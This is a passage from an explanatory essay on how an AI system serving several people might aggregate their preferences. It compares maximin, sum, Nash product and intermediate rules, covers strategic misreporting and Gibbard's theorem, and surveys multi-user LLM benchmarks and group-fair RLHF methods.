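$$U_A U_B = \frac{U_A U_B}{(U_A+U_B)^2}\times(U_A+U_B)^2 = \text{IA}\times(\text{total})^2$$

A drink therefore does well if its total is large and divided fairly equally among the guests. The four example cups have products of 12, 40, 44 and 24, so the rule picks the third cup, as maxsum does.

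An advantage of the Nash product is that multiplying one person's numbers by a constant doesn't change which option wins. If Archie had used a scale twice as large, all his numbers would double and so would every product, so the third cup would still win. Maxsum would switch to the fourth cup. But the product depends on where each scale starts. Subtracting 3 from everyone's numbers changes the second cup's to 2 and 5 and the third cup's to 1 and 8, so the second cup wins by 10 to 8.

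In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested the product against the sum. They described three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by shortening the wait for an appointment, and asked which was the best compromise. In the main set of scenarios, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. Where the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers followed the product and 37 followed the sum. The other 63 were for a proposal that neither rule favoured. Charts raised support for the product to between 145 and 165 answers, and the highest figure came from a chart designed to display the sum.

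These results are strong evidence against the sum but weak evidence for the product. With only those three numbers available, there is just one kind of choice on which the rules strictly disagree:

| Proposal | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 101 and 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| 51, 51 and 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The second proposal is also the best under maximin, and anyone who likes equality or simply notices three identical numbers would choose it too. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose it. When the product and the sum agreed on the best proposal, people picked it in only 56 of 132 answers without charts, not much better than guessing. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, showed the same pattern more strongly, following the product in 63 of 72 answers where the rules disagreed but picking the best proposal in only 16 of 40 where they agreed.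 People and GPT-4 may have chosen the equal split simply because it was easy to spot.

Moore and colleagues report that people also strongly preferred the product to the minimum. This evidence must come mainly from a second set of scenarios, with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101. In the main set, the product always agrees with the version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off group. Plain maximin differs from the product there only when it ties, for instance when every proposal leaves some group with 1, and preferring the better proposal in a tie is not evidence against helping the worst-off. The researchers also chose the random scenarios to compare the product with the sum, so any that separate the product from the minimum do so by chance.

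There are many other rules between the sum and the minimum. Moore and colleagues, following the economist Hervé Moulin, place them all in one family with a single setting, $\alpha$, for how much priority the worse-off get. A standard way to write the score is

$$\sum_i \frac{U_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the sum. At 1, the formula is undefined, so a sum of logarithms replaces it and ranks the options the same way as the product. At 2, the rule picks the option with the smallest sum of reciprocals, $\frac{1}{U_A}+\frac{1}{U_B}$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin. The table compares these rules on two of the example cups and on the extreme test.

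| Rule | 5 and 8 | 4 and 11 | Picks | 5 and 5 | 4 and 80 | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha=0$) | 13 | 15 | 4 and 11 | 10 | 84 | 4 and 80 |
| Product ($\alpha=1$) | 40 | 44 | 4 and 11 | 25 | 320 | 4 and 80 |
| Reciprocals ($\alpha=2$, lowest wins) | 0.325 | 0.341 | 5 and 8 | 0.400 | 0.263 | 4 and 80 |
| Minimum | 5 | 4 | 5 and 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 and 5 |

Someone who followed the reciprocal rule would choose the same cup as maximin in the hotel and still take the 80 in the extreme test. The same is true for any $\alpha$ between about 1.5 and 4. Someone who chooses the second cup may therefore be giving the worse-off guest extra weight but not absolute priority, and Harsanyi's most damaging examples would not apply to that view.

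The 2020 study tested none of these intermediate rules, and some of its tables can't separate them from maximin. In the four tables where every drink has the same total, the product ranks the drinks as maximin does. In the four where the worse-off guest always gets the same amount, maximin ranks all the drinks equally, so the product's ranking can't conflict with it. That leaves twelve tables in which the rules could conflict. Gates and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could add the product or the reciprocal rule to the model and test whether either predicts people's choices better than maximin.

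## What the findings mean for an AI system that serves several people

Even if new tests confirmed that maximin best describes what people choose, a designer would still have to decide whether an assistant should choose the same way. Gates and colleagues leave that question open, but they think decisions affecting many people should be ones those people endorse. This is probably the best reason for a designer to care about the drink task. A family has to live with its robot's choices, and will accept them more easily if the robot follows a rule the family would have followed.

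### What the numbers stand for

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues instead that the right rule depends on what people's stated preferences express. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a reasonable way to measure enjoyment but a poor way to decide whether to offer the model, because users' enjoyment doesn't override the copyright holders' claims. Giving the copyright holders a veto might be more appropriate.

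The same goes for judgments about harm. If most of the people rating a model's answers don't notice an antisemitic trope, the average rating won't reflect it. The developer might do better to give extra weight to raters from the group it targets, since they probably know more about the harm it does. This favours a minority, as maximin often does, but here the reason is that the minority's judgment is better evidence.

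In practice the two views conflict less than they seem to. Most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents chose the maximin division when the fruit supplied vitamins, but most did not when it was a matter of taste, so people's intuitions depend on whether the numbers measure need or enjoyment. The drink task supports maximin for mild enjoyment of something nobody needs. That finding applies to a robot choosing dinner for a family without allergies, but the task is weak evidence about medicine or harmful speech.

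The hotel manager can compare the guests' numbers, trusts those numbers, and serves only two people of equal standing. Even a dinner robot would lack these advantages.

### Comparing one person's numbers with another's

Suppose Archie triples all his numbers in the example table. He may enjoy drinks three times as much as the manager thought, or he may just tend to use big numbers.

| Cup | Archie (tripled) | Ben | Minimum | Sum | Product |
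|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 36 |
| Second | 15 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 120 |
| Third | 12 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 132 |
| Fourth | 36 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 72 |

Maximin moves from the second cup to the third, Ben's favourite, because Ben now looks like the worse-off guest whatever the manager serves. As with the doubled scale, maxsum switches to the fourth cup, Archie's favourite, and the Nash product stays at the third.

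One remedy is to rescale everyone's numbers so that they add up to the same total, as Fickinger and colleagues assume in part of their July 2020 paper. That would cancel the tripling. But if Archie really does care three times as much, rescaling would erase that difference, as the Nash product also does. A child who can't stand one of the dinners would count the same as a parent who slightly prefers another. The designer can't tell from the numbers alone whether the tripling reflects how much Archie cares.

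### When people have a reason to lie

The guests in the drink task tell the truth, but they'd often do better by lying. In the original table, if Ben says the second cup is worth 3 to him instead of 8, its minimum drops to 3, and maximin serves the third cup, which Ben likes best. Under maxsum, Archie can say the third cup is worth 2 to him instead of 4. Its total then falls to 13, so the fourth cup wins with 14, and Archie gets 12.

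Maximin is especially easy to abuse. If Archie states 1 for every cup except the fourth, the first three cups have a minimum of 1 and the fourth has a minimum of 2, so maximin picks the fourth. Ben gets 2, the lowest number in the table, even though the rule is meant to protect the worse-off guest. If Ben does the same in favour of the third cup, all four cups tie. The Nash product can also be abused, since Archie can get the fourth cup by stating 1 for the second and third.

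Fickinger and colleagues study this problem as a multi-principal assistance game, in which one robot acts for several people and has to learn their rewards by watching what they do. A single person has no reason to mislead the robot, because the two share the same goal. With several people, the robot pursues some combination of their interests while each person pursues their own.

They connect the game to a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A rule is "straightforward" if each person has a way of responding that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard proved in 1973 that, if people can have any preferences at all, a straightforward rule that doesn't use chance must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person dictate. In 1978 he showed that adding chance helps little, because a straightforward rule must then be a lottery over rules that each either have two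 possible outcomes or let one person choose. So with four drinks on the menu, a designer can't solve the problem with a cleverer rule for combining preferences.

People still have an incentive to exaggerate when an assistant watches them instead of asking what they want. Fickinger and colleagues had a simulated robot pool two people's demonstrations and apply maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the 2020 drink model. The method matches the average of the demonstrations, so if one person puts two spoons of sugar in the tea and the other wants the robot to use four, the second person should demonstrate six to bring the average to four. In a small grid world, honesty was the second person's best strategy when the two people's tastes overlapped, but not when they were opposed. By December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues had shown that a computer can find the best exaggeration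 quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

### Learning from people's own work

Their real-world example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist post has consequences for whoever writes it. They propose that robots should likewise learn from things people do for their own benefit. Person $i$ then cares about

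$$\beta R_i(\text{own work}) + R_i(\text{robot's work})$$

where $R_i$ is the person's reward and $\beta$ is how much their own work matters compared with the robot's. (This is a different $\beta$ from the one for noisy choices.) Misleading the robot now means doing one's own work badly. Fickinger and colleagues prove that nobody gains by it if $\beta$ is greater than $M/\gamma$, where $M$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one.

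The hotel manager could watch which of the four drinks the guests buy for themselves. The largest number in the table, $M$, is 12. The gap between favourite and second choice is 7 for Archie and 3 for Ben, and $\gamma$ is the smaller of these, so $M/\gamma = 12/3 = 4$. The guests have no reason to mislead the manager if their own drinks matter to them more than four times as much as the shared one.

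That condition is hard to meet. In the grid world, the second person became honest only when their own work counted about 100 times as much as the robot's. People usually want an assistant so that they can do less themselves, and a robot that cooks every dinner will rarely see what the family would have cooked. The method can still help when the condition isn't fully met. In a vote among three people on three options, a person could gain by lying for a third of possible preferences when their own choice had no consequences for them. The share fell to a ninth when that choice mattered as much as the group's.

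People's own choices also reveal too little about their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option has the largest total and is best under maximin, but neither person would choose it for themselves, so a robot that saw only their favourites would miss it.

They solve this by letting people take turns acting through the robot, which carries out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. This makes people move on to their second and third choices, so the robot learns their whole ranking. It still doesn't learn how strongly they feel, and with $K$ options the best possible total can be up to roughly $\sqrt{K \log K}$ times the total it achieves. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), researchers have since studied truthful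 reporting for language models too, including ways of weighting people's feedback.

### Users with different authority

Archie and Ben have equal standing, but the people giving instructions to a commercial AI system often don't. Anthropic lists three kinds of principal for its model Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on it, and the end users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for prioritising and reconciling instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whose interests come first isn't a purely technical matter.

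A ranking of this kind can settle a conflict between a company and its customer. It doesn't help when a parent and a child are both users and want different dinners, unless somebody also ranks the users. For people of the same rank, the assistant still needs an aggregation rule.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, combine the two ideas. Their assistant chooses the action $a$ that solves

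$$\max_a \sum_i w_i U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

Someone outside the system sets the weight $w_i$ on each person's utility $U_i$. The system may take only actions in the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$, however much utility another action would produce. This set excludes any action that satisfies a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, and any that reveals private information to someone without permission to see it.

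Harsanyi proved that an assistant must use a weighted sum of its principals' utilities if it and all its principals follow the axioms of expected utility theory and it always agrees with them when they are unanimous. But the theorem does not determine the weights, which can change the decision. Giving Archie a weight of 3 has the same effect on maxsum as tripling his numbers, so the manager serves the fourth cup. A designer who misjudges how somebody uses the scale therefore accidentally changes how much influence that person has.

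Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on three tasks set in simulated workplaces. In the first, coworkers of different ranks gave the model instructions, and it had to follow the senior person where the instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the checkable requirements, such as word limits, when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Qwen3.5-397B fell further, from 92.4% to 82.0%.

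Conflict may not explain the whole drop. For four other models, the researchers took conflicting scenarios and gave each model only a top-ranking person's request. Two improved, by 6 and 11 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 got 7 points worse.

The second task was to give restricted information to authorised users and nobody else. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy, but fulfilled authorised users' requests only about 60% of the time. Claude-Sonnet-5 did so 84% of the time, but leaked more, scoring 91.1 for privacy.

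In the third task, the model had to find a meeting time that suited every required participant, so any of them could veto a slot. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. When the researchers let one organiser with everyone's calendars speak for the whole group, the four models they tested did 15 to 32 points better. A large part of the difficulty was evidently keeping track of who wants what, which the hotel manager never has to do.

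These tests measure how well models obey priorities that somebody has already set. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work, and describe their ranking by seniority as a feature of the benchmark and "not a recommendation". AI companies have also released newer models since the tests were run.

### Larger groups

Gates and colleagues expect their results to hold for three recipients but don't know whether they would for larger groups, where the numbers are harder to think about and people may use other shortcuts. Maximin can also require a larger total sacrifice as a group grows. Suppose Archie is joined by several guests who all have Ben's tastes, and the manager is choosing between the second cup (5 for Archie, 8 for each of the others) and the third (4 for Archie, 11 for each of the others). Maximin selects the second cup however many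 guests there are, although each of them gets 3 less so that Archie can get 1 more.

| Guests like Ben | Total, second cup | Total, third cup | Maximin picks | Reciprocal rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 15 | Second | Second |
| 2 | 21 | 26 | Second | Third |
| 99 | 797 | 1,093 | Second | Third |

With 99 such guests, each would lose 3 points under maximin, 297 in all, so that Archie could gain 1. The reciprocal rule, which gives worse-off people extra weight but not absolute priority, switches to the third cup once there are two such guests. An experiment with three guests, Archie and two others, could therefore distinguish these rules, which pick the same cup when there are only two guests. It would hardly be more difficult for participants.

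Lying also becomes a bigger problem. In a group of 100, one person can get their favourite under maximin by rating every other option 1, provided everyone else rates that favourite above 1. Under maxsum, with ratings from 1 to 12, one person can change an option's total by at most 11.

Even if everyone is honest, maximin may barely distinguish between options when the group is large. If each person has an independent 5% chance of hating any given drink, the chance that somebody hates it is about 10% for two people and 92% for fifty. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the related point that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as more people are included.

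Developers who train language models on feedback from many people can avoid some of this by applying maximin to groups instead of individuals. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward model to everyone's judgments and then trains the language model to score well on it. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that this lets majorities dominate. In a controlled test, learning each group's preferences separately narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Overall accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, so helping the worst-served group didn't make results worse on average.

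MaxMin-RLHF goes further. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), it learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. This prevents any single person from dictating the result, but the designer has to decide what the groups are, and the method doesn't protect someone who is badly off in a group that is otherwise doing well. *SharedRep-RLHF* also points out that a small worst-off group supplies few judgments to learn from, so its reward model may be inaccurate for the people the method is meant to help.

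Training a model to maximize the minimum reward across groups may not produce the highest minimum. *APPA* (2026) compared several ways of combining groups' rewards, using questions on which people in different countries disagree. The model matched the worst-served group's opinions less well under the minimum rule than under an adaptive method. A designer who cares most about the worst-off group may therefore do better to train the model with another rule and use the minimum score to judge the result.
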